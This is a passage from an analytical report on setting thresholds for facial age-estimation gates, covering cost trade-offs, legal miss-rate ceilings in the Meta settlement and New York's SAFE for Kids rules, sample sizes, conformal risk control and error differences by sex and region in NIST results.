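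That remedy can deter the adults it is meant to help. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version who felt that the steps for leaving it invaded their privacy. Some of them will presumably never complete the check, so their rejection will be permanent. A provider can measure this by counting how many rejected adults start the check, finish it, or leave.

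Stigma is harder to measure. A refusal that mentions child abuse accuses the user of something terrible. At R = 200, about 199 of every 200 cases blocked near the threshold involve adults, so the accusation will nearly always be false there. The message should therefore be neutral. The provider also needs a much higher probability before it suspends an account or reports a user to the police, since a false report harms an adult far more than a missing picture does. A ratio chosen for blocking pictures can't be used to decide when to take those steps.

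Staff time is easier to count. In the example with a million cases, raising roc-000's threshold from 25 to 28 holds about 58,000 more cases for review. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes about 484 hours, or roughly three-quarters of an hour for each extra minor caught. Reviewing sexual material can also distress reviewers, which is a reason to consider more than their wages.

Some of this work arises whether or not the gate was right, as when staff log a held case or answer an appeal. The earlier derivation assumed that correct decisions cost nothing. If handling each held case costs v, measured in false rejections, the limit becomes

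p > (1 + v) / (1 + R)

With v = 0.5 and R = 200, the limit rises from about 0.5% to 0.75%. Handling costs are therefore a reason to loosen the gate slightly, but when R is this large, they rarely matter as much as an error in the base rate.

### Adding a second check to the rule

So far the gate could only release or block. Doctors often have a third option, ordering a test before deciding on treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for that situation. Testing becomes worthwhile at the lower probability of disease, and at the higher one the doctor should treat without testing. An age gate with a fallback check has the same structure.

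Suppose the fallback check never makes a mistake and does k times as much harm as a false rejection. In the same units, the average harm is p × R from releasing a case, 1 − p from blocking it, and k from checking it. Checking is better than releasing when p is above k / R, and better than blocking when p is below 1 − k. If k is 0.1 and R is 200, the gate should release cases with p below 0.05%, block those above 90%, and check everything in between. This gate stops far more people than one without a fallback, but ultimately rejects very few adults.

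These limits are sensitive to errors in the check. If it misses one minor in ten, the expected loss from checking a case is 0.1 + (0.1 × p × 200), and the upper limit falls from 90% to about 4.3%. Above that probability the gate should block outright, because checking has a higher expected loss than blocking.

An identity document is fairly close to a perfect check of a user's age, but a synthetic person has none, and human reviewers are unreliable near 18. Providers of image models should therefore expect to block many borderline images without a second check, at least where missing a minor would be serious.

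### Whether any finite ratio is acceptable for illegal sexual imagery

Many people would reject this calculation for sexual images of minors. They would say that no amount of convenience for adults can offset the wrong of such an image, and that a company that equates one image with 200, or 200,000, blocked adults has already accepted that it will produce some. Criminal law is closer to this view than to the cost rule, since courts do not excuse an illegal image on the grounds that the service that made it was useful to other people.

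The usual reply is that an infinite ratio would make the gate block everyone. As the ratio R grows, the limit 1 / (1 + R) shrinks towards zero, and the gate must block every case with any chance of involving a minor. No age estimator can rule that out completely, even for a face that looks 45. Elkan shows that blocking every case is also the best policy if wrongly blocking a case is no worse than rightly releasing it.

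Declining to name a ratio doesn't avoid the trade-off either. A provider that runs roc-000 at 25, has 1% minors in its traffic and decides against 28 is acting as if its ratio were below 87. It might be embarrassed to defend that number, which is a good reason to work it out. (Some laws and policies set a maximum miss rate instead of a ratio, which the next section covers.)

This reply shows only that a provider running the gate must accept some trade-off. The provider could instead decide not to offer the feature, and then nobody would need to estimate an age for it.

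Under the cost rule, a high enough ratio R justifies closing the feature, which rejects every adult and misses no minors. With 1% minors, closing it is better than running roc-000 at a challenge age of 28 once R exceeds about 4,400, or regula-000 once R exceeds about 18,800. A challenge age above 28 might do better than either option, so exceeding these ratios means that 28 is not good enough, not necessarily that the feature should close. Someone who thinks a single illegal image is worse than 20,000 refused requests can therefore conclude that neither estimator is good enough at 28 without treating the ratio as infinite.

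The provider can keep the restriction fairly narrow by refusing all sexual images, whatever age the people in them appear to be, while still letting the designer make the casino poster. Adults lose a lawful use, and some will reasonably resent it. This seems the better choice for a general image service, because sexual images are a small part of its purpose and the harm from a miss is grave. In the UK, refusing these images may also exempt the service from the duty to check users' ages, provided the safeguards work. A company whose whole business is adult content can't refuse all sexual images and stay open. It has to weight missed minors very heavily relative to rejected adults, accept the rejections that follow, and close if its classifier still can't meet the standard.

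Refusing all sexual images doesn't quite eliminate illegal ones, because the classifier that recognises sexual content also makes mistakes. Only withdrawing the image model would bring the number to zero. Most people who reject finite ratios probably don't want that, so they too accept some small risk in exchange for a useful product. Their objection is still a strong argument against taking that risk to offer sexual images.

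OpenAI faced a similar choice with its planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, though it would have checked users' ages to keep minors from accessing erotic content, not to prevent images of minors. According to The Decoder, the company's age detection classified about 12% of minors as adults, and its wellbeing advisory board voted unanimously against the plan. Among 100 million under-18s, that error rate would mean 12 million missed minors. At R = 200, they would weigh as much as 2.4 billion false rejections. This weighting would favour keeping the feature closed unless teenagers were much less interested in it than adults. OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely but said the mode was still coming.

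## Meeting a maximum error rate set by law or policy

A law, a court order or a company's own policy can limit the share of minors a gate may miss. The provider then doesn't need a cost ratio to choose the challenge age. It has to stay within the permitted miss rate and reject as few adults as it can. Two American documents from the summer of 2026 contain such limits, one for Meta alone and one for social media platforms in New York.

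### The constrained problem

Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who posed the same problem for hypothesis tests in 1933. For an age gate it reads:

choose T to minimise the false-rejection rate, subject to miss rate ≤ α

When a law or policy caps the miss rate at α, say 3%, the provider uses the lowest challenge age that meets this limit, since any higher one rejects more adults. If several age groups have their own limits, the provider finds the lowest challenge age that meets each group's limit and uses the highest of these.

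*Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, contrasts capping an error rate with weighting both types of error. Weighting requires the provider to know how serious each type is, and it doesn't explicitly limit either error rate. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example of two equally common groups whose scores overlap. The threshold that minimises total errors, a score of 1, misclassifies 15.9% of the group that is more important to classify correctly. Raising the threshold to 1.65 reduces this to 5%. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, errors in the other group rise from 15.9% to about 36%.

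The constrained problem needs no base rate either, because the miss rate is calculated only among minors. A 3% ceiling therefore allows 30 misses among 1,000 minors and 30,000 among a million, and the provider gains nothing under the rule by missing fewer. For example, regula-000 misses 2.4% of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25 and a little under 10% at 22, so with a 10% ceiling for 17-year-olds, the constrained solution is about 22. A provider that switches to a better estimator but keeps its miss rate at the ceiling will challenge fewer adults and miss the same share of minors.

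### The ceilings for Meta and New York

Meta's maximum error rates come from a consent judgment, a court-enforceable settlement with nearly every US state. Zweifel-Keegan's *Getting to 'yes' on safe social media for teens* reports that Meta has a year to bring the share of minors it wrongly identifies as adults below 3% at ages 13 to 15 and below 10% at ages 16 and 17. The limits are looser for technology that Meta develops itself, if it works differently from commercial methods such as facial age estimation. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* dates the judgment to 26 August 2026, so the year ends in late August 2027. AFP's *Meta's teen safety deal runs into an unsolved problem* (2026) points out that nobody has yet worked out how to make age checks reliable.

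New York's Attorney General released final rules under the SAFE for Kids Act in July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027. They limit the share of minors that an age check may wrongly classify as adults to 0.1% at ages 0 to 7, 1% at 8 to 13, 2% at 14 and 15, 8% at 16 and 15% at 17 (Biometric Update, *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*).

Separate error limits by age stop a vendor from offsetting poor results for 17-year-olds with good results for six-year-olds, who are easier to classify. A Utah law, which a court has blocked for now, would instead require 95% accuracy overall. If minors made up 1% of traffic, a gate that let everyone through would be 99% accurate even though it blocked no minors.

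Meta's permitted rate excludes minors who got through by tricking the check, while New York separately requires each method to detect at least 98% of attempts to trick it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a US research centre, objected to that figure when the rules were still a proposal. In *KGI Comments New York SAFE for Kids Act NPRM Dec 2025*, Rescorla and Cooper (2025) argue that a detection rate means little without a standard set of attempts to test against, because software could catch 98% of crude attempts and still be easy to fool. They would prefer platforms to document the steps they take against the most common tricks, which is closer to Ofcom's approach.

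New York also has two standards for inconclusive results, such as a photo too dark to produce an estimate. Every method must meet the "accuracy minimum", which leaves inconclusive results out of the miss rate. At least one method must also meet the "total accuracy minimum", which adds minors with inconclusive results to the missed minors. In the proposal, both standards had the same percentages. (Zweifel-Keegan writes that New York counts inconclusive results, which is right only for the total accuracy minimum.)

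That stricter standard could exclude some products. In the NIST test, jumio-000 gave no estimate for 4.3% of the border photos of young adults. If it failed as often on photos of 14- and 15-year-olds, those failures alone would exceed the 2% limit for that age group.

New York's proposal could treat an estimate such as 22 at a gate set at 25 either as inconclusive or as a finding that the user is a minor. Rescorla and Cooper found the proposal unclear on this, though its examples pointed to the second reading. If such estimates counted as inconclusive, every 17-year-old whom the software placed at 18 or above would count against the software. By their reading of NIST's results, even the best algorithms place over 25% of 17-year-olds at 18 or above, so none could meet the 15% limit under the total accuracy minimum.

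The proposal set no limit on false rejections. Software that classified everyone as a minor would have no misses and no inconclusive results, so it would meet every error limit in both standards. The Attorney General reasoned that platforms already want to let adults in. Rescorla and Cooper doubt that this incentive is enough, because each additional method adds expense and work for the platform. In an Australian trial they cite, Yoti's facial estimator rejected 53% of 18-year-olds, 50% of 19-year-olds and 32% of 20-year-olds. Not all adults this young could use an identity document instead, since a 2020 survey suggests that 15% of Americans aged 18 and 19 had no valid government photo ID.

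One proposal would have replaced the total accuracy minimum with a cap on the share of adults who fail every method a platform offers. The final rules kept both original standards, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, though testers must also measure false rejections.

The ceilings apply to each method, not to each user. If a 17-year-old can try three methods that each pass 15% of 17-year-olds, and the methods' errors are independent, the chance of passing at least one is 39%. Rescorla and Cooper asked for certification reports to include the combined error rate of all the methods and the challenge age the testers used.

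An accredited outside tester must certify each method every year, and the platform must keep the results for at least ten years (ZwillGen, *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark*, 2026).

### Whether any of these numbers binds a generative tool

The error-rate ceilings in New York's rules and the Meta judgment mostly don't apply to generative models. New York's rules cover platforms whose users spend at least 20% of their time on feeds that use personal data to recommend other people's posts. Ordinary chatbots and image tools that only return pictures to the person who requested them have no such feed. A video generator whose app also recommends other users' clips might have one, and its operator should measure how much time people spend there. The Meta judgment binds only Meta. Both sets of ceilings concern the user's age, so neither applies to a gate based on the age of the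 person depicted, and the criminal law on sexual images of minors has no permitted error rate.

ZwillGen advises companies outside the New York law to compare their age checks with it. That is sensible for a user gate, but the law's error limits reflect a particular harm. A 17-year-old whom a New York platform mistakes for an adult gets a personalised feed and notifications at night, while an adult it wrongly rejects can still use the service without that feed. A 15% miss rate may be tolerable there, but it would be very hard to defend for a gate on sexual content, and harder still for one on sexual images of people who might be minors.

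Ofcom sets no maximum error rate. Its guidance calls for age checks that are technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair, and the provider has to produce the evidence. Australia's law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having social media accounts, and it doesn't set a fixed error rate either. Under this kind of standard, a regulator can object to a carelessly chosen threshold even when the error rate looks acceptable. But a provider can't tell beforehand whether the regulator will accept a threshold that misclassifies 5% of 17-year-olds as adults.

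The age-check industry wants numerical performance limits. Biometric Update's *New York's proposed age assurance rules 'clearest and smartest' to emerge* says the UK's legislation lacks minimum performance levels, and its later article says that Ofcom now has the task of refining its definition. Vendors have a commercial interest in published limits, since meeting them helps them sell their products. Verifymy, which sells an email-based check that New York allows, praised the state's limits for 16- and 17-year-olds as "pragmatic".

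### An ordinary estimator against both sets of limits

NIST reports miss rates for each year of age. Averaging them over the ages in a legal bracket gives a rate to compare with the maximum allowed error rate. The table shows these averages for roc-000, the middling algorithm from the earlier sections.

| Rule and ages | Ceiling | T = 25 | T = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 13 to 15 | under 3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
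| Meta, 16 to 17 | under 10% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| New York, 14 to 15 | 2% | **2.9%** | 0.6% |
| New York, 16 | 8% | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| New York, 17 | 15% | 10.3% | 2.3% |

*Miss rates of roc-000 on application photos, NIST results to 28 August 2025, with equal numbers at each age. The row for ages 13 to 15 uses only 14- and 15-year-olds.*

At a challenge age of 25, roc-000 meets both of Meta's ceilings but exceeds New York's 2% limit for ages 14 and 15. The application photos include no 13-year-olds. Younger teenagers pass less often, so including 13-year-olds would probably lower the average pass rate for Meta's younger group. Checking roc-000 against New York's limits for children under 14 would require other data.

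The result for Meta's younger group, 2.9%, is also very close to the 3% limit. That figure is based on equal numbers of 14- and 15-year-olds. If more than about three in five were 15, the rate would exceed 3% with the same software.

A challenge age of 28 satisfies every limit in the table, but the solution to the constrained problem is the lowest age that does. If the miss rate falls by the same proportion with each year added to the challenge age, a challenge age of 26 would miss about 1.6% of 14- and 15-year-olds, which is within New York's limit. By a similar interpolation, it would reject about 12% of adults aged 18 to 71, compared with 15.7% at 28. A provider would have to measure both rates at 26 before relying on them.

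A provider weighing both errors, with a cost ratio of 200 and 1% minors in its traffic, chose a threshold of 28 for this algorithm. A threshold of 25 or 26 would be enough to meet the ceilings. But a ceiling only sets a maximum error rate, so a provider that accepts that cost ratio should still use 28.

These figures describe an old version. ROC entered roc-002 in February 2026, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark*. That version had the lowest average error of any entry for several groups, but its false positive rate ranked 25th for ages 17 to 22.

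### How many minors a test needs

NIST has very large samples, but a provider may have only a few hundred minors in its held-out data with which to choose the threshold that gives the intended error rate. *Imbalanced classification* warns that if the provider lowers the challenge age until the measured miss rate just reaches the ceiling, the true rate has a real chance of being higher.

The simplest proof is a test with no misses. If 3% of all minors would pass the gate, the chance that none of 99 randomly chosen minors passes is 0.97⁹⁹, or 4.9%. A clean result with 99 minors therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 3%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the smallest sample that can support such a claim:

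n = log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up

Here δ is the accepted risk of being wrong, 5% in this case.

| Ceiling | Minors needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 15% | 19 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 8% | 36 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Each age bracket needs its own sample. Proving that a classifier meets New York's limit for children under 8 requires a sample of nearly 3,000 children that age, although they are the easiest minors to recognise.

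Demanding no misses at all is harsh on good software. An estimator that truly misses 1% of minors has only a 37% chance of a clean result with 99. A larger sample can tolerate a few misses, and the same 2016 paper provides an "umbrella algorithm" that works out how many. It works with any classifier that produces a score:

1. The provider takes n held-out minors and sorts their estimated ages from lowest to highest.
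2. For each position k in that list, it calculates the chance that a cut at the k-th estimate has a true miss rate above α. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, restate the formula:

   v(k) = Σ C(n, j) × (1 − α)ʲ × αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

3. It takes the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than δ, and passes only cases with estimates above that cut.

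With 299 minors, a 3% ceiling and δ = 5%, k is 296. The threshold is then the fourth-highest estimate, and three of the 299 minors pass. The chance that the true miss rate is above 3% is about 2%. Allowing a fourth miss would raise that chance to 5.3%, just over the accepted risk.

A wider buffer makes it much easier to prove that the error rate is below the limit. Suppose the provider tests roc-000 on 299 minors aged 14 and 15. At a challenge age of 28, it has about a 91% chance of seeing three misses or fewer. At 25, the chance is about 3%, because the true rate of 2.9% is so close to the 3% limit. The provider would then need to test more than 30,000 minors for an even chance of proving that the rate is below the limit.

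The guarantee assumes that the held-out cases are independent, and the 2016 paper does not cover dependent data. Ten photos each of 30 teenagers provide much less evidence about the error rate than one photo each of 300 teenagers. The provider also loses the guarantee if it calibrates several classifiers and keeps the one that performs best on the minors used for calibration.

If some people labeled as minors in the held-out set are really adults, their high age estimates raise the threshold, and the gate rejects more adults than the maximum miss rate requires. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this by taking the threshold from a lower position in the sorted list of estimates, while still keeping the true miss rate within the limit with high probability. To use this method, a provider has to know roughly how often its labels are wrong. For synthetic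 people, a second panel of raters could be used to estimate that rate.

New York's proposal was vague about sample size. It called for "statistically significant" results with a high confidence level and a low margin of error, using the state's population as a baseline. Rescorla and Cooper call this technically unsound. Statistical significance applies to testing hypotheses, not measuring a rate. The population's size has almost no effect on a sample's precision, and a margin of error is meaningless without a stated confidence level. They suggest requiring each measurement to be accurate to within X% at a confidence level of Y%. X would have to differ between brackets, because a margin of one percentage point is fine for a 15% limit but useless for a 0.1% limit. An upper bound on the miss rate, as in the table of sample sizes, seems better suited to checking a maximum error rate.

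### Conformal risk control

A provider can accept a weaker promise in return for fewer rejected adults. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a way to choose a setting so that the expected loss on the next case stays within a target. For an age gate, the loss is 1 if a minor passes and 0 otherwise. In the form given by *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026), which applies the method to finding where sounds come from, the rule becomes:

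choose the lowest T for which m(T) / n ≤ α − (1 − α) / n

Here m(T) is the number of held-out minors who pass at challenge age T. The inequality rearranges to

m(T) + 1 ≤ α × (n + 1)

The extra 1 on the left counts the next minor, whose result is unknown, as a miss. With 299 minors and a 3% target, the right-hand side is 9, so the rule allows 8 misses, whereas the umbrella algorithm allowed 3.

The rule limits the next minor's chance of passing to at most 3%, averaged over all the held-out samples the provider might have drawn, so a particular gate can still miss more than 3% of minors. With 8 misses among 299 minors, the measured rate is 2.7%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about 4.8%. If many providers calibrated their gates this way, with 299 minors each, about 46% of the gates would have a true miss rate above 3%.

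In this example, a provider that simply required a measured rate of 3% or less would also allow 8 misses. The correction matters more in small samples. With 50 minors, the simple rule allows one miss and conformal risk control allows none.

The umbrella algorithm seems the better choice for a legal ceiling, because a tester will measure one product and won't average it with others. Conformal risk control suits an internal target when the provider recalibrates the gate often on fresh data, because high and low miss rates then balance out over time. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows that the standard rule can leave part of its permitted error unused. It gives a way to reclaim that part, but the improved rule still controls only the average error.

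Conformal risk control also requires a loss that never rises as the gate becomes stricter. The miss rate meets this condition, but a loss that combines missed minors with rejected adults does not, because raising the challenge age rejects more adults. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the usual guarantee can fail for such losses, and that choosing among more settings then requires a larger sample. A provider using the method should therefore apply it only to the miss rate and fix everything except the challenge age beforehand.

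### Margins fixed in advance and margins read off the test

The estimator in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* shows how much a result can depend on when somebody chose the margin. Its developers built it to help staff of Aadhaar, India's national identity programme, find people who had given a false age. They tested it on 283,515 images with three margins around the age of 18:

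| Margin | Minors passed | Adults rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67% | 2.35% |
| 1.8 years, fixed in advance | 2.15% | 0.78% |
| 2.9 years, read off the test set | 1% | 0.38% |

Both errors fall as the margin grows because it extends to both sides of 18, whereas a buffer alone can't reduce both. With a margin of 1.8 years, estimates from 16.2 up to 19.8 lead to a document check, and the study counts an adult as rejected only if the estimate is below 16.2. A gate that checks the age of a depicted person and has no fallback check would also have to reject adults with estimates in that range.

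The margin of 1.8 years is a tenth of the age limit of 18. At an age limit of 5, the same rule let through 0.77% of the people it should have stopped, and at a limit of 60 it let through 0.17%. The rule is easy to apply without held-out data, but it doesn't keep the error rate at a chosen level, as stated in the study.

The developers chose the 2.9-year margin because it was the smallest that passed no more than 1% of minors in the test set, so the result on that set was certain to meet the 1% limit. They warn against comparing such figures across systems and recommend treating them as the best the software might do in use. Because the test set had so many images, chance probably made the result look only slightly better, and a change of camera or population is a larger risk. Chance alone would be a serious problem in a test set with 299 minors. A buyer should ask whether the vendor fixed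 the margin before or after seeing the test results.

These percentages also cover everyone under 18, including babies, so the miss rate for 17-year-olds must be well above the average. The labels are people's declared birth dates, which the software is meant to check, so some apparent errors may be false declarations that it correctly detected.

### Classifiers that give a score instead of an age

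Some classifiers return a score between 0 and 1 for "minor" instead of an age. A score of 0.9 means a 90% probability only if about 90% of the pictures with that score show minors. This property is called calibration, and a classifier can lose it when the base rate changes or when the pictures come from a new image model.

Miscalibrated scores are a bigger problem for the cost rule than for a ceiling. At a cost ratio of 200, the cost rule blocks a picture when the probability of a minor exceeds 0.5%, so the provider has to know whether one in 200 pictures with a score of 0.005 shows a minor. Checking that takes thousands of labelled pictures with scores near 0.005. To meet a ceiling, the provider needs only the order of the scores, even if they aren't true probabilities. It sorts held-out pictures of minors by score and sets the cut so that the share that passes stays within the limit. The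 cut is still valid only for the image model that made those pictures.

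## Checking errors by sex, ethnicity and adult age

A gate can keep its average rate of missed minors under the ceiling and still miss one group of minors many times as often as another. It can also reject some groups of adults far more often than others, with the largest differences by age.

### Adults under 30

With a challenge age of 25, regula-000 rejects 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds in NIST's application photos. NIST's table lists the 4% and 12% it accepts as false positives because the table also covers a legal age of 21, at which neither group should pass. The rates below come from the appendix to the report by Hanaoka and colleagues and are averaged over the same twelve groups of sex and region as NIST's miss rates.

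| True age | regula-000 | roc-000 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 96% | 86% |
| 20 | 88% | 71% |
| 22 | 73% | 52% |
| 24 | 50% | 34% |
| 26 | 29% | 21% |
| 28 | 13% | 11% |
| 30 | 5% | 6% |

*Share of adults rejected at T = 25, application photos, NIST results to 28 August 2025.*

If a service's adults are spread evenly between ages 18 and 71, those under 25 make up 13% of them but about 80% of regula-000's false rejections. People aged 25 to 29 account for most of the rest, and a 45-year-old will hardly ever be rejected.

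Because of the buffer, even a perfect estimator would reject adults under 25. Any rejection of someone 25 or older is an estimation error. Better software can reduce those errors, but only a lower challenge age or a good fallback check will help a 20-year-old.

The designer's poster falls in the worst part of this range. If the woman at the casino table looks exactly 23, and regula-000 is as accurate on the poster as on office photographs, the gate will reject the poster about 62% of the time.

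### Missed minors by sex

In NIST's August 2025 results, 30 of the 33 algorithms wrongly passed girls more often than boys among 14- to 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25. Yoti-003, for example, passed 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys. Neurotechnology-000 was one of the three exceptions, passing 17.8% of girls and 24.8% of boys.

These rates depend partly on how many 14- and 17-year-olds of each sex were in the photographs. Among 17-year-olds alone, with each region of birth given equal weight, yoti-003 still passed about 11% of girls and 2% of boys, so the age mix doesn't explain the difference.

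The estimator built for India's Aadhaar programme shows a milder version of the same pattern. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* reports an average error of 2.79 years for men and 3.10 for women, with the largest gap at ages 15 to 20. The developers suggest that cosmetics and styling make women's ages harder to estimate. They warn that a gap of 0.3 years is little guide to harm, and that an audit should compare the decisions people receive. They do not break down their error rates at the age limit of 18 by sex.

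### Missed minors by region of birth

NIST has no record of anyone's ethnicity, so it uses region of birth as a stand-in. It leaves out countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, such as the United States, the United Kingdom and France, because birthplace is weak evidence of ancestry there. The grouping is coarse, since "West Africa" covers eight countries and Nigeria alone has several large ethnic groups. None of the six regions is in Latin America, so a provider with many users there will need other evidence.

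Error rates can differ greatly by region of birth and sex. At a challenge age of 25, cvut-001, from the Czech Technical University, passed 46% (±5 percentage points) of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and 3% (±1 point) of boys born in Eastern Europe. The figures for regula-000 were 7% (±2 points) and 0%.

NIST reports the zero with a margin of error of zero, which should not be taken literally. As the sample sizes in the previous section show, zero errors among 299 boys would show only that the true rate is below 1%.

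Girls born in West Africa had the highest miss rate at age 17 for more than 20 of the 33 algorithms, but the group that fares worst depends on the product. Dermalog-001, for example, passed 31% of East European girls and 7% of West African girls. Guest and colleagues attribute such errors to the under-representation of some groups in the training data, which would explain why the errors differ between developers.

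A regulator that checks only the average can miss these differences. At a challenge age of 25, roc-000 misses 10.3% of 17-year-olds, which is within New York's ceiling of 15%. But it misses 22% (±4 points) of West African girls, 18% (±4) of East African girls and 17% (±2) of East Asian girls. Software that met the ceiling in a mixed test could therefore exceed it on a platform whose users came mainly from these groups.

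Differences in error rates between groups also depend on the camera. Ondato-001 passed 6% of 17-year-old East African boys in office photographs and 30% in border webcam photographs, while its rate for South East Asian girls fell from 11% to about 2%. With youverse-000, the rate for East African boys rose from 12% to 83%. A provider that compares groups only on good photographs may therefore misjudge which group most needs protection.

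Newer algorithms seem to have narrowed some gaps. Biometric Update reports that, in NIST's May 2026 results, Innovatrics cut its average error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years, and Cognitec cut its average error for East African women. These are average errors, so a buyer should still ask for the 2026 miss rates for 17-year-olds in each group.

### Whether the same groups have fewer rejected adults

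If an estimator overestimates a group's ages, it should miss more of that group's minors and reject fewer of its adults. NIST's tables of acceptance rates allow a test of this. Each cell below gives the share of 17-year-olds missed, followed by the share of adults rejected, averaged over ages 18 to 24.

| Sex and region of birth | regula-000 | roc-000 | yoti-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female, West Africa | 9% / 60% | 22% / 50% | 14% / 57% |
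| Female, East Africa | 7% / 66% | 18% / 58% | 11% / 56% |
| Female, South Asia | 3% / 78% | 7% / 76% | 12% / 53% |
| Female, South East Asia | 2% / 75% | 13% / 52% | 14% / 46% |
| Female, Eastern Europe | 2% / 80% | 2% / 82% | 5% / 71% |
| Female, East Asia | 1% / 83% | 17% / 50% | 12% / 52% |
| Male, West Africa | 3% / 71% | 11% / 51% | 4% / 69% |
| Male, South East Asia | 1% / 85% | 11% / 52% | 3% / 65% |
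| Male, South Asia | 1% / 82% | 4% / 67% | 2% / 66% |
| Male, East Africa | 0% / 74% | 7% / 54% | 1% / 69% |
| Male, East Asia | 0% / 90% | 12% / 50% | 2% / 66% |
| Male, Eastern Europe | 0% / 88% | 0% / 86% | 1% / 77% |

*T = 25, application photos, NIST results to 28 August 2025. The margins on the miss rates are up to 4 percentage points.*

The prediction mostly holds. Ranking the twelve groups by each error gives a rank correlation of about −0.8 for all three algorithms, where −1 would be an exact reversal. With regula-000, West African women have the most missed minors and the fewest rejected adults. East European men have no recorded misses, and the gate rejects 88% of their young adults.

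The estimator gives West African teenage girls the least protection and lets young West African women through most easily, so calling it "biased against" West African women is too simple. Which effect matters more depends on what the gate protects. On a gate for sexual content, it is surely the weaker protection of teenagers.

Some groups do worse on both errors, though. Yoti-003 misses 14% of 17-year-old West African girls and rejects 31% of 24-year-old West African women. For South East Asian males of the same ages, the rates are 3% and 22%. Overestimation alone can't raise both rates, so the estimates for West African women must also be more scattered, or the overestimation must shrink between 17 and 24.

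Underestimation can cause false rejections well above the challenge age. Roc-000 rejects 22% of South Asian women aged 30 but only 1% of East Asian men that age. Youverse-000 rejects 48% of East Asian women aged 30 and 25% of those aged 34. The 34-year-olds are nine years above the challenge age, so their rejections result from the software's error rather than the buffer.

### Equalised odds

Equalised odds is a fairness criterion that requires minors in every group to have the same chance of passing and adults in every group to have the same chance of being rejected. A single threshold generally can't meet both requirements.

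To see why, suppose that the errors for each group follow a normal distribution with average μ (the bias) and standard deviation σ (the spread), and that neither changes with age. For a typical 17-year-old, aged 17.5, the distance to the challenge age T in standard deviations is

(T − 17.5 − μ) / σ

For a typical 22-year-old, aged 22.5, it is

(T − 22.5 − μ) / σ

The first distance determines the miss rate and the second determines the false-rejection rate. If two groups have the same miss rate and the same false-rejection rate, they must have the same two distances. The first distance minus the second is 5/σ, so the groups also have the same spread, and hence the same bias. A single threshold therefore gives equalised odds only if the estimator has the same bias and spread for both groups.

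Separate thresholds would help if the groups differed only in bias. For example, the age estimates for two groups might both have a spread of three years, with no bias in the first group and an overestimate of two years in the second. At a threshold of 25, the gate would miss 0.6% of 17-year-olds in the first group and 3.3% in the second, and it would reject 80% of 22-year-olds in the first group and 57% in the second. Raising the second group's threshold to 27 would give it the same rates as the first.

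Separate thresholds also fail when the spread of errors differs between groups or the bias changes with age. Roc-000 misses 7% of both South Asian girls and East African boys at age 17, but at age 24 it rejects 58% of the South Asian women and 22% of the East African men. Lowering the threshold for South Asian women and girls would shrink that gap, but it would also let more of the girls through.

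Two groups of adults can have the same rejection rate at every age and still have different overall rates. If one group's adults are mostly 20 and another's are mostly 40, the gate will reject far more of the first group. A provider should therefore compare the groups at each age before attributing the difference to the estimator.

### Testing the remedies on the numbers

The table shows how different remedies affect the gap between girls and boys. NIST does not publish rejection rates by sex at a challenge age of 28, so the figures marked ≈ are the rates at a challenge age of 25 for people three years younger. This approximation seems reasonable near the threshold, because with both sexes combined, yoti-003 passed 7.3% of 20-year-olds at a challenge age of 28 and 6.7% of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25.

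| Remedy | Girls missed | Boys missed | Women of 24 rejected | Men of 24 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yoti-003, 25 for everyone | 5.6% | 0.8% | 25% | 30% |
| yoti-003, 28 for females, 25 for males | 1.4% | 0.8% | ≈ 55% | 30% |
| yoti-003, 28 for everyone | 1.4% | 0.3% | ≈ 55% | ≈ 74% |
| regula-000, 25 for everyone | 1.2% | 0.3% | 47% | 54% |

*The miss rates are for ages 14 to 17 in application photos.*

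Keeping yoti-003's threshold at 25 for everyone is the simplest policy, but it leaves girls seven times as likely as boys to get through. Separate thresholds for each sex nearly close that gap. However, they turn a small difference in how often young women and young men need a second check into a large one, because more than half of women aged 24 would need one. The provider would also have to know each person's sex before applying the rule, and if it guessed wrong, it would apply the wrong threshold.

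A single threshold for everyone, strict enough for the group on which the classifier performs worst, avoids that problem. With yoti-003, it protects girls as well as the separate thresholds do, but about three-quarters of men aged 24 would have to complete the check to get access.

The same approach can deal with regional differences. At a threshold of 25, regula-000 misses 9% of 17-year-old West African girls, against an average of 2.4% for all 17-year-olds. Raising the threshold to 28 cuts the average to about a fifth. If the girls' rate falls in the same proportion, it will be about 2%, close to the average at 25. The change also rejects about another 6% of adults aged 18 to 71. It would reject around 95% of 24-year-old East Asian men, up from 70%, although the gate already hardly ever missed East Asian boys at 25.

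That could still be the right decision. The earlier break-even ratio for this move, about 440 rejected adults per extra minor caught, was an average over all groups. The miss rate would fall nearly four times as much among 17-year-old West African girls as it would on average, so the move looks much better on a service with many users like them.

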